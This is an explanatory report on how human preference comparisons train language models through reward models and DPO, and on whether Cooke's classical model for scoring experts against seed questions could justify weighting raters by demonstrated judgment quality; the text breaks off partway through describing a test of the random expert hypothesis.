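# Weighting human feedback providers by demonstrated judgment quality

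## How human preferences train a model, and why raters usually count equally

Developers first pre-train a large language model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to predict the next word. In supervised fine-tuning, they then give it good answers to imitate. Most developers next ask people, called raters (or annotators or labelers in many papers), to compare pairs of the model's answers, and use these comparisons to train it further. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard version, each judgment has the same influence on the model, whoever made it.

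Risk analysts who collect estimates from experts have long tested those experts on questions with known answers and given more weight to the ones who do well. Whether the same practice would improve preference data depends on how a single judgment affects a model's training.

### From one comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggests checking a current source. The rater prefers the second answer. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up one preference pair.

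Developers ask for choices because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, especially when tone or tact matters and no single text is correct. The choice is only relative, so a pair can be useful even when both answers are wrong, as Lambert points out in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters often also record how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale for this, then reduced each rating to "A" or "B" for training.

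The pairs go into a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that outputs words, and put in a layer that outputs one number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose Ramaphosa 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would yield the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

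Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.31 if the rater picked Ramaphosa and 1.31 if the rater picked Zuma. The less probable choice also changes the scores about 2.7 times as much in this example. If the reward model is sensible, a careless click that contradicts it therefore changes it more, at that step, than a careful click that agrees with it.

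In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Liu and colleagues explain that optimization can concentrate on the answers whose scores are too high, so a reward model with a small average error can still produce a badly behaved language model. Wordy, repetitive answers are a familiar result. Errors in the labels therefore matter more than one would expect from their number alone.

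Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with a measure of how much more likely the language model is to give an answer than it was at the start.

### Where equal weighting comes in

The Bradley-Terry formula includes a score for each answer but no term for the rater. Liu and colleagues spell out the underlying assumption that all raters share one preference mechanism, so it makes no difference who supplied a label. They add that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled judgments as typical of current practice.

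The training loss also weights labels equally. Each of n labels gets a weight of 1/n, and DPO averages over its pairs in the same way. Raters can still have unequal influence, because someone who judges 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who judges 100, regardless of skill.

When several raters judge the same pair, the standard way to merge their labels is a majority vote, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Diverging Preferences*. The alternative is to keep each vote as a separate training example. Suppose three of four raters choose A. If the developer keeps all four votes, the best-fitting probability that a rater prefers A is 0.75, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. A majority vote records only "A" and discards the fourth rater's vote, so that pair, taken alone, pushes the score difference up without limit. Neither method gives the fourth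 rater's vote more weight if that rater was the only one who checked the facts.

Keeping every vote has limited benefit. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets, with and without all the votes. Even the models trained on all the votes scored contested pairs about as decisively as pairs on which raters agreed.

Equal weighting is defensible if disagreement is mostly random error, because errors in opposite directions cancel and a developer needs no record of who rated what. Convenience is another reason for it. Outsiders can't score raters without their individual votes, and the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied had been public only with merged labels until the team released the individual votes with the help of the datasets' creators.

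### Why raters disagree

Raters often disagree. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four raters each, Zhang and colleagues found that raters diverged on 39% of pairs, even after excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five raters each, the figure was 24%. Such disagreement can have at least four causes.

Carelessness is the simplest source of rater error. Raters get tired, hurry, or click the wrong button. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue as an influence on human judgments and notes that a rater's labels can also drift over time. When the mistakes are random, collecting more votes per pair will cancel out much of their effect.

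Errors that come from a lack of knowledge are harder to average out. A rater who does not follow South African politics may well prefer the answer "Jacob Zuma", which is short and sounds confident. If most raters share that gap in knowledge, the majority is wrong. Zhang and colleagues traced 14% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref, and 24% in HelpSteer2, to answers with factual errors or other outright defects. Such errors can be hard to spot, and raters who do spot them may disagree about how much they matter.

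Raters can also read the task differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may apply their own reading consistently. Prompts can be ambiguous too. One in HelpSteer2 asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One answer describes itself as a robust server and the other starts behaving like a database waiting for a command, and both are fair readings of the prompt.

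Finally, raters may understand the task the same way and know the same facts but want different things. Often the difference is only a matter of taste. Preferred length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, more than any other cause. In one such pair, the responses took 356 and 53 words to discuss whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Other cases are more serious, such as a pair of responses about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, where one model rejected the idea and the other listed methods. Expertise does not remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), experts' ratings diverged because they held different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile.

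Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preference rather than error. That seems right, but the percentages are rough because they come from small hand-coded samples, one disagreement can have several causes, and the coders agreed with one another only moderately well.

A single reliability number does not capture these distinctions. Four raters could each match the answer key on 70 of 100 test pairs for different reasons. The first guesses on 60 pairs, gets half of those right, and is correct on the rest. The second is sound except on the 30 medical pairs. The third believes that "helpful" means "brief". The fourth thinks the model should refuse far less often than the key's author thinks it should. The guesser should get fewer tasks or less weight, the second rater no medical questions, and the third better instructions. Giving the fourth less weight is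 a decision about whose values the model should follow.

More data of the same kind may not resolve this. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation between raters from systematic variation, because a model can learn only the systematic part. A single number per rater cannot represent that distinction. Statisticians do fit such numbers, usually as a noise parameter for each rater, but Liu and colleagues object that this parameter stays fixed across topics, while a rater may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, also cite a proof that choices between two answers cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a varied group of raters; raters have to rank three or more answers to show it.

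### Testing raters and weighting their judgments

The proposal borrowed from risk analysis is to mix in seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will know but the raters do not. Raters who score well on these count for more on the target questions, where no answer is available. The best-known scheme for experts is the "classical model" of Roger Cooke, a risk analyst. In the four-rater example, if the dissenter's record earned a weight of 4 and the other three raters had a weight of 1 each, the dissenter would win four to three.

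The South African pair would make a usable seed question because anyone can look up who was president. The necklace pair would not, because scoring raters on it would reward those who share the organiser's taste in length. The case for the proposal is therefore strongest where raters differ because of carelessness or ignorance, and much weaker where they differ in interpretation or values.

Developers already control the quality of ratings in other ways, which are easy to confuse with weighting. Screening tests candidates before the work starts, and those who fail never rate anything. Everyone who passes counts equally, whatever their score. Filtering removes labels or whole pairs after the rating is done. Lambert reports that buyers of preference data expect to throw out a larger share of a vendor's early batches because of poor quality. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs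 with high disagreement.

Weighting keeps every label but adjusts how much each one counts. Rater weights can change which response wins only where raters disagree. Filtering tends to remove those contested pairs, so a developer who drops them first leaves little for the weights to decide. Some developers give disputed pairs less weight, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, but that is a judgment about the question, not about which rater to trust.

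### What human preference data still does

In the first years of RLHF, people were the only workable source of comparisons, but AI models now provide them too. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles and a language model picks whichever of two answers fits them better. Training then uses that choice as it would a human's. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on these methods, says that this general kind of AI feedback eventually became the default. Price is an obvious reason, since by his figures a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI label costs less than a cent.

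Mathematics and programming tasks often need no judge, because software can check the final answer or run the code. Liu and colleagues regard these checks, known as verifiable rewards, as a complement to human feedback, because they measure only a narrow part of quality and miss things like tone. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback for work that software cannot check. A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer, and AI models now often write the list and do the marking.

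The largest developers still use human comparisons in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, states that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, without separating human from AI sources. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes "human-preference data" in post-training. None of these documents gives quantities. Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though academic studies find that AI preferences perform comparably. According to Lambert, nobody has published a study of the right balance between the two across subjects.

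Some of the research Lambert cites found that the best mix sends most pairs to an AI judge and the difficult ones to people. If developers work this way, human raters get the pairs on which differences in skill, interpretation and values are most likely to divide them, so equal weighting matters more than it did when people rated everything. Lambert also offers the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and more bias. Weighting raters is meant to reduce the noise, but it could add bias if the seed questions reward a particular taste. Each judgment also costs a dollar or more, and every seed question takes the place of a training label, so weighting has to improve the data more than those extra labels would.

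## Cooke's classical model for scoring and weighting experts

In 1988, Roger Cooke and two co-authors proposed scoring experts against known answers, and Cooke published the full theory in a 1991 book. He called his method the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it as in classical statistics. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, list uses in investment banking, volcanology, public health, ecology and aeronautics, and *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses it to combine answers from several language models. Analysts usually use the model when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody has measured and that experts disagree about. They need a single estimate that also shows how uncertain it is.

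### What the experts provide

Experts answer each question by giving the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their probability distribution for the true value. Suppose the question is what percentage of children in a country are unvaccinated. An expert who answers 4, 7 and 15 believes there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 4, an even chance that it is below 7, and a 5% chance that it is above 15. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

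Seed and target questions have the same format. The seed questions should be close enough to the experts' field that they can give a sensible range. Many studies use about ten seed questions.

A rater who chooses between two answers provides much less than this. Cooke and Goossens (1999) point out in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* that paired comparisons contain no statement of uncertainty. The formulas below therefore cannot be applied to preference data unchanged.

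### The calibration score

Once the true values are known, the analyst checks how often they fell where the expert thought they would. Colson and Cooke use the example of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. On ten seed questions, an expert should expect one true value outside the range. If the expert's probabilities are right, the chance of three or more outside is 0.07, of four or more 0.01, and of five or more 0.002, so three misses could be bad luck, but five probably mean the expert's probabilities are wrong.

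The classical model applies the same reasoning to all four intervals. Let M be the number of seed questions, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) the shares of true values that fell in each interval, and p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) the shares the expert's percentiles imply. The gap between them is

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent of one another, 2M·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that this distribution produces a value at least as large as the one observed. Scores near 1 are good, and scores near 0 mean that the expert's probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

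In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) describe an expert with ten seed questions and s = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). Each outer interval adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069, and each inner interval adds 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047. The total is 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. A chi-square variable exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so the score is 0.83. This is the highest score possible with ten questions, because 5% of ten is half a question, and a perfect score of 1 requires at least twenty questions.

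In Hanea and Nane's next example, a second expert gives the same answers except for four medians, which exactly equal the true values. The counting rule puts a true value that equals the median in the interval below it, so the shares become (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and the score drops to 0.39. They consider both experts well calibrated and advise against treating such a difference as meaningful. They think the score can distinguish good calibration from poor, with 0.05 as a common cutoff, but can't distinguish between well-calibrated experts. They add that the chi-square curve is a poor approximation with only ten questions.

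Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, agrees that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but defends using ten by arguing that the differences usually are large. That is a fair defence of using the score as a rough filter, but the weights depend on its exact value. If the two experts' ranges were equally informative, the expert with four perfect best guesses would get less than half the other's weight.

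### The information score

An expert can be well calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be useful. Colson and Cooke compare two experts' ranges for the share of a population exposed to a hazard, 0.03 to 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.10. If the experts are equally well calibrated, the narrower range is more useful.

To measure this, the analyst compares the expert's distribution with a background distribution, usually a flat one. It covers every expert's percentiles and the true value if known, plus a margin of 10% on each side. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background that fall in the expert's four intervals, the score for one question is

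information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Suppose an expert estimates a percentage by answering 40, 50 and 60, and the background is flat from 0 to 100. These answers divide the background into shares of 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, and the score is about 1.15. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, so doubling the width roughly halves the score in this case. The score also depends on how the probability is spread within the range. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 span 60 points but also score 1.15, because they place 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

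An expert's overall information score is the average of their scores on the seed questions. The true value affects the score only by helping to set the range, so experts can raise their scores just by moving their percentiles closer together. The other experts' answers also help set the range and therefore affect the score, and analysts cannot strictly compare scores across studies.

### From scores to weights

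The model multiplies the two scores. Ignoring the cut-off for now, expert e's weight is

w(e) = calibration(e) × information(e), divided by the sum of these products over all experts

TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *The calibration score of the DM (2)* works through a fictional case with three experts and five seed questions about intelligence in primary school children and success in life. A table lists each expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each question.

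| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 24 | 11 | 68 | 47 | 31 |
| Expert A | 2, 5, 7 | 12, 13, 15 | 87, 89, 92 | 2, 5, 8 | 48, 50, 52 |
| Expert B | 20, 23, 34 | 8, 10, 11 | 60, 70, 90 | 20, 35, 45 | 30, 35, 40 |
| Expert C | 20, 25, 28 | 10, 13, 15 | 65, 67, 70 | 42, 44, 46 | 32, 33, 35 |

Expert A gives narrow ranges and misses every time. Expert B gives wide ranges and misses once. Expert C gives ranges nearly as narrow as A's and misses twice, each time by one unit.

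| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0, 2 | 0.000036 | 1.418 | 0.00005 | 0.00007 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 0.608 | 0.558 | 0.339 | 0.434 |
| C | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0.327 | 1.354 | 0.443 | 0.566 |

A has the highest information score, about 2.5 times B's, but B's calibration score is about 17,000 times A's, so A gets almost no weight. C's calibration score is a little over half of B's, but C gets more weight than B because its information score is 2.4 times as high.

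The model is designed so that an expert cannot make up for bad calibration by giving very narrow ranges. Cooke calls calibration a fast function and information a slow one. Within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Cooke and Goossens illustrate the speed of calibration with a coin that lands heads six times in ten tosses. One expert had put the chance of heads at 1/2, and another at 1/10. The chance of six or more heads is about 0.38 if the first expert is right and about 0.0001 if the second is, so ten tosses are enough to separate them by a factor of thousands.

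The speed depends on how many independent questions the analyst believes there are, because M multiplies the gap between s and p. Seed questions are often related. If several concern prices in different regions and an unexpected shock raises all the prices, every expert misses several questions in the same direction because of one error. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts whose probabilities were exactly right. When the questions were strongly related, up to 68% of these experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. In three social science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

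Calleo's simplest correction replaces M with this smaller effective number. If the five questions in the Delft example were equivalent to only two and a half independent ones, A's calibration score would rise to about 0.009 and A's weight from 0.007% to roughly 1%. B and C would still dominate. In real studies the effect is moderate. Calleo recalculated the weights in 45 published studies, setting the effective number of seed questions at between half and four fifths of the actual number. More than 5% of the total weight shifted between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies, depending on the fraction.

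### Combining the answers

The weights apply to the experts' whole probability distributions. The combined probability of each possible value is the weighted average of the probabilities the experts gave it. Statisticians call this method a linear pool, and Cooke calls the resulting distribution a "decision maker".

On question 4, where the true value is 47, A's range ends at 8 and C's begins at 42. With equal weights, a third of the combined probability comes from A, and the combined percentiles are 2.55, 34.28 and 45.78. With performance weights, they are 21.02, 42.80 and 45.97. Both ranges end just below the true value, but the performance-weighted median is much closer to it.

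Averaging the experts' percentiles would be simpler, but it can hide disagreement. On question 4, a plain average gives about 21, 28 and 33, a fairly narrow range that doesn't overlap A's or C's.

The analyst can score a combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. In the Delft example, the performance-weighted combination has a calibration score of 0.61 and the equal-weight combination 0.41. This comparison is biased toward performance weights because the analyst set them using the same five questions. A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights.

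### The cut-off

The full model adds a cut-off, α, and gives a weight of zero to any expert whose calibration score is below it, whatever their information score. With a cut-off of 0.05, A drops out of the Delft example and the other two weights hardly change. With a cut-off of 0.5, only B remains, even though C has the higher product.

Cooke describes three ways to choose the cut-off α. The analyst can set it at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it low enough that every expert keeps some weight. The third way, called optimization, is to try each possible cut-off, score the resulting combination on the seed questions, and keep the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. Optimization typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

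A calibration cut-off can exclude a combination of experts that would have performed better. Cooke and Goossens report in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* that, in a Dutch study of office rents, optimization gave all the weight to one portfolio manager, who had a calibration score of 0.33. Combining this manager with a colleague who scored 0.02 would have produced a better result, but any cut-off low enough to admit the colleague would also have admitted another manager, who scored 0.15. Cooke and Goossens accept this limitation because weights chosen freely to maximize the combined score often bear little relation to each expert's performance, and experts could tilt their answers to get the result they want.

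The same study shows that estimates can be closer to the truth but worse calibrated. The equal-weight combination's medians were slightly closer to the actual rents than the performance-weighted combination's, but its calibration score was only 0.06, against 0.33. Most of the rents fell below the equal-weight medians. Cooke's model does not score closeness, because errors in different units, such as euros and kilometres, cannot be averaged.

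Experts with zero weight still affect the result, because their answers help set the range for each question. In a study of ice sheets and sea level, Hanea and Nane found that two experts held all the weight, but removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

### Global and item weights

The weights described so far are global: each expert has one weight for every question, based on their average information score. Item weights use the information score for the question at hand:

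w(e, i) ∝ calibration(e) × information(e, i), if calibration(e) ≥ α, and zero otherwise

Here i is the question. The analyst can calculate information scores for target questions too, since the scores do not require the true answer. An expert who knows little about one target question can give a wide range and lose influence on that question alone. This works only if experts recognise the limits of their knowledge. Cooke cites anecdotal evidence that item weights improve on global weights as experts get more training in stating probabilities.

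Item weights only partly account for people knowing some subjects better than others, because the calibration score, which largely determines an expert's weight, is the same for every question. An expert who is well calibrated on volcanoes but badly calibrated on earthquakes gets one calibration score for both.

### Rewarding honest answers

When experts' weights depend on their answers, they may have a reason to misstate their beliefs. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is strictly proper if experts can maximize their expected score only by stating their true beliefs.

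Some natural rules fail this test. Cooke and Goossens discuss one, the "direct rule", which scores experts by the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose an expert believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Stating these honestly gives an expected score of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. Claiming to be certain of the first outcome gives 0.5, so the expert can expect a higher score by exaggerating. The quadratic rule corrects this by doubling the probability given to the actual outcome and subtracting the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. The expected score is then still 0.38 for the honest answer, but falls to zero if the expert claims certainty.

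Cooke scores an expert's answers together as a set. Rules like the quadratic rule score one answer at a time, and he objects that adding up those scores can miss obvious failures. Suppose an expert gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each of 100 coin tosses. Heads and tails earn the same score on every toss, so the expert's total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. But 100 heads in a row would be overwhelming evidence that the expert was wrong about the coin, and that evidence comes from the pattern of outcomes.

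In Cooke's other example, two forecasters each give 1,000 daily probabilities of rain. The first forecaster's probabilities match the observed frequencies perfectly and the second's are badly off, but the second gets the better quadratic score. Cooke takes this as a reason to reject such rules for weighting experts. But the quadratic score combines calibration with how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones, so the second forecaster must have separated them better. Someone who could correct the stated probabilities might prefer those forecasts. The classical model makes no such correction, so it needs experts whose probabilities are usable as they stand.

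Cooke's scoring rule is strictly proper only in the long run. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) proves this for the product of calibration and information with a cut-off above zero. Roughly, as the number of seed questions grows, experts who misstate their beliefs can expect to fall below the cut-off and get zero weight, while honest experts can expect a positive weight. The proof assumes that experts regard the questions as independent. Calleo notes critics' objection that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. The objection is reasonable for a study with ten seed questions, since Cooke's proof applies only as the number of questions becomes very large.

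### Rational consensus

Cooke and Goossens say that whether performance should determine an expert's influence depends on the purpose of the study, so it can't be decided by mathematics alone. They distinguish three purposes. A census of expert opinion aims to represent the views in a field. For a census, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests in its guidance that one outlier in a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. A study that seeks political consensus weights experts by the interests they represent, usually by including equal numbers from each group and giving the groups equal weight. Under rational consensus, the parties agree on a method before they know its result, and anyone who later rejects the result has to show that the method violated some requirement of science.

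Cooke proposes four principles that such a method must satisfy:

- **Scrutability:** reviewers can inspect all the data and tools and reproduce the results. Studies publish the experts' names, but not who gave which answer.
- **Empirical control:** the analyst checks the experts' answers against observations, which is the purpose of the seed questions.
- **Neutrality:** the method encourages experts to state their true opinions. This is why Cooke insists on a proper scoring rule.
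- **Fairness:** nobody judges the experts before their answers have been scored. All start out equal, though they may end up with very different weights.

Hanea and Nane acknowledge that some researchers reject the classical model, but say they know of no one who has shown that it violates a further condition for rational consensus. Cooke thinks someone could accept all four principles and still prefer another method, but would then have to say what condition the classical model fails to meet.

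Empirical control limits the questions the model can handle. Cooke and Goossens treat uncertainty as something that observation removes, so a target question must concern something observable, at least in principle. Experts aren't needed to estimate the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, and they can't help with the inclinations of a god, because there are no relevant measurements. A substance's toxicity to humans is a suitable question because researchers could measure it but do not, and data from other species can supply seed questions. Cooke and Goossens conclude that without suitable seed questions, rational consensus is not feasible and the analyst should aim for a census or a political consensus instead.

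They also separate uncertainty from ambiguity, which people resolve by agreeing on what words mean. Raters who disagree because they read "helpful" differently need a clearer question before anyone can score their answers. Raters who disagree about what is good or acceptable pose a harder problem, because it is not obvious what observation would show who is right.

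## Do performance weights beat equal weights among experts?

Performance weights usually beat equal weights on the measure Cooke designed, even on questions that weren't used to set the weights. The advantage comes from narrower ranges rather than better calibration, so the result has limited relevance to raters, who don't give ranges.

Most of the evidence comes from professional studies that used the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 of them, done between 2006 and March 2015 for clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. Colson and Cooke judged each method of aggregating the answers by its combined score, the product of calibration and information.

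### Scores on the questions that set the weights

Performance weights with an optimized cut-off had a higher combined score than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. On average the score was 3.4 times as high with global weights and 3.9 times as high with item weights. (These averages are geometric means, in which a doubling in one study and a halving in another cancel out.)

Within a panel, the best expert's calibration score was on average about 890,000 times the worst expert's. An analyst who used only the best expert would have scored 1.8 times as high as one who weighted the panel equally.

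The one exception was a study labelled Nebraska, which had four experts. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert with narrow ranges and a calibration score of only 0.03, while the equal-weight combination scored 0.37.

As in the Delft example, this comparison favours performance weights. Without an optimized cut-off, equal weights were better calibrated in 30% of the studies. Doing well here is a minimum requirement, since a method that failed even this comparison would not be worth testing further.

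### Clemen's leave-one-out test

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested performance weights on questions that had not been used to calculate them. Because the answers to target questions rarely become known, he removed each seed question in turn, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the removed question's answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable would occur by chance about one time in five.

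Lin and Cheng later ran the same kind of test on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, then on 40 studies and found none. Colson and Cooke distrust both results, because Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from those in the original studies.

Replying to Clemen in *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) objected that removing a question favours the experts who did badly on it. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) illustrates the problem with a coin. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If each expert's weight depends on the probability they gave to the actual tosses, each gets half the weight, and the combined probability of heads is 0.5.

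When one tail is removed, the first expert looks four times as good as the second and gets a weight of 0.8. The combined probability of tails, the outcome to be predicted, therefore falls to 0.32. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined probability of heads to 0.32. Over ten tosses, the test multiplies the likelihood of the weighted combination by (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 0.01.

The example depends on the even split, though. If a fair coin instead lands heads seven times and tails three times, the test errs in the other direction, making the weighted combination look about 1.6 times as good as equal weights, although equal weights would predict new tosses better. With a simple score like this one, such errors cancel out over many samples. They may not cancel exactly for Cooke's calibration score, which is computed from a set of answers together, but the example does not show that the test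 is biased in general.

His stronger point is that the weights are unstable. In a study of how radioactive material disperses in the atmosphere, one expert had a weight of 0.77 based on all 23 seed questions. Removing one question could move that weight to anywhere between 0.41 and 1. This instability makes the leave-one-out test noisy, but it is also a problem for the weights, because a real study has to pick one set. In economic forecasting, too, a simple average often beats weights that are better in theory, because small samples give poor estimates of those weights.

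### Splitting the seed questions

An alternative is to divide the seed questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set, which scores the result. Cooke first did this with 13 studies that had at least 16 seed questions, using each half to set weights for the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, and he put the probability of so many wins by chance at 0.0012. That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the two halves of a study as independent, although the same experts answered both. The advantage remains when the results are counted by study. Performance weights won both halves in nine studies, lost both in two, and won one half in each of the other two.

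Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani then tried every possible split in 62 studies. Ten seed questions alone allow 1,022 splits. According to Cooke, performance weights came out ahead in 45 of the 62 studies, and their combined score was on average 2.46 times as high. (Colson and Cooke later gave this figure as 2.25.)

Colson and Cooke ran a corrected version of Eggstaff's program on their 33 studies, focusing on splits with 80% of the seed questions in the training set. For each study, they averaged the scores over all such splits. A study with ten seed questions, for example, has 45 ways to choose eight for training and two for testing. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of 26 or more wins would be 0.001.

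The average advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 on the original questions to 1.44. The size of the training set also matters. When it contained only 20% to 40% of the seed questions, performance weights won in 19 or 20 studies, which could easily be luck. Averaged over all sizes, they won in 23 studies, with a p-value of 0.018. Training on 80% of the questions is sensible because the resulting weights resemble those an analyst would use, but it is also one of the choices more favourable to performance weights.

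Results varied widely between studies. In one, the combined score with performance weights was 7.5 times as high as with equal weights. In another, from San Diego, it was less than half as high, and performance weights did worse at every training set size. The number of experts and the number of seed questions did not predict how well performance weights would do. The best predictor was the calibration of the panel's best expert. Where that expert scored above 0.05, the average advantage of performance weights was 1.54, and elsewhere it was 1.14.

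### Narrower ranges, slightly worse calibration

On the held-out questions, performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights. With 80% of the questions in the training set, their calibration score was about three quarters of the equal-weight score, and their information score was about double. Multiplying 0.75 by 2 gives 1.5, close to the overall advantage of 1.44, so the advantage comes entirely from the higher information score.

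Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the collection to 49 studies and found the same pattern. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them. The average calibration score on held-out questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. They regard this loss as modest, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5, and they stress that doubled information means ranges roughly half as wide. Narrower ranges are very useful to someone deciding how high to build a dike, provided the true values fall within them as often as they should.

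These tests are not good at checking that. With only two test questions, the best possible calibration score is 0.94, and it falls to 0.19 if one of the two true values lies outside the range. Averaging over many splits smooths the scores but does not add questions. Cooke calculated that it would take about 90 studies with ten seed questions each to distinguish perfect calibration from mild overconfidence (90% ranges that contain the truth 80% of the time). He says the gap between the calibration scores of performance and equal weights is typically about as small as the gap between those two cases. The narrower ranges could therefore be somewhat overconfident without these data showing it clearly.

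Performance weights also remain unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues examined 560 training sets of 13 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. They concluded that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights, which is what a client receives.

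### The random expert hypothesis

Cooke and colleagues used the same 49 studies, which had 530 experts and 580 seed questions, to test the "random expert hypothesis" that experts' scores differ only by luck. If it were true, there would be no reason to weight experts differently. Some might have been tired or happened to get questions that suited them, and a new set of questions could reverse the order.

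They did so by scrambling the panels. For a panel of 15, they created 15 artificial experts by randomly shuffling the real experts' answers to each question among them, so that each artificial expert got one answer per question. Each question keeps the same set of answers, so the equal-weight result doesn't change, but the shuffling breaks up any consistent skill. They scrambled each panel 1,000 times and compared the scores with those of the real panel.

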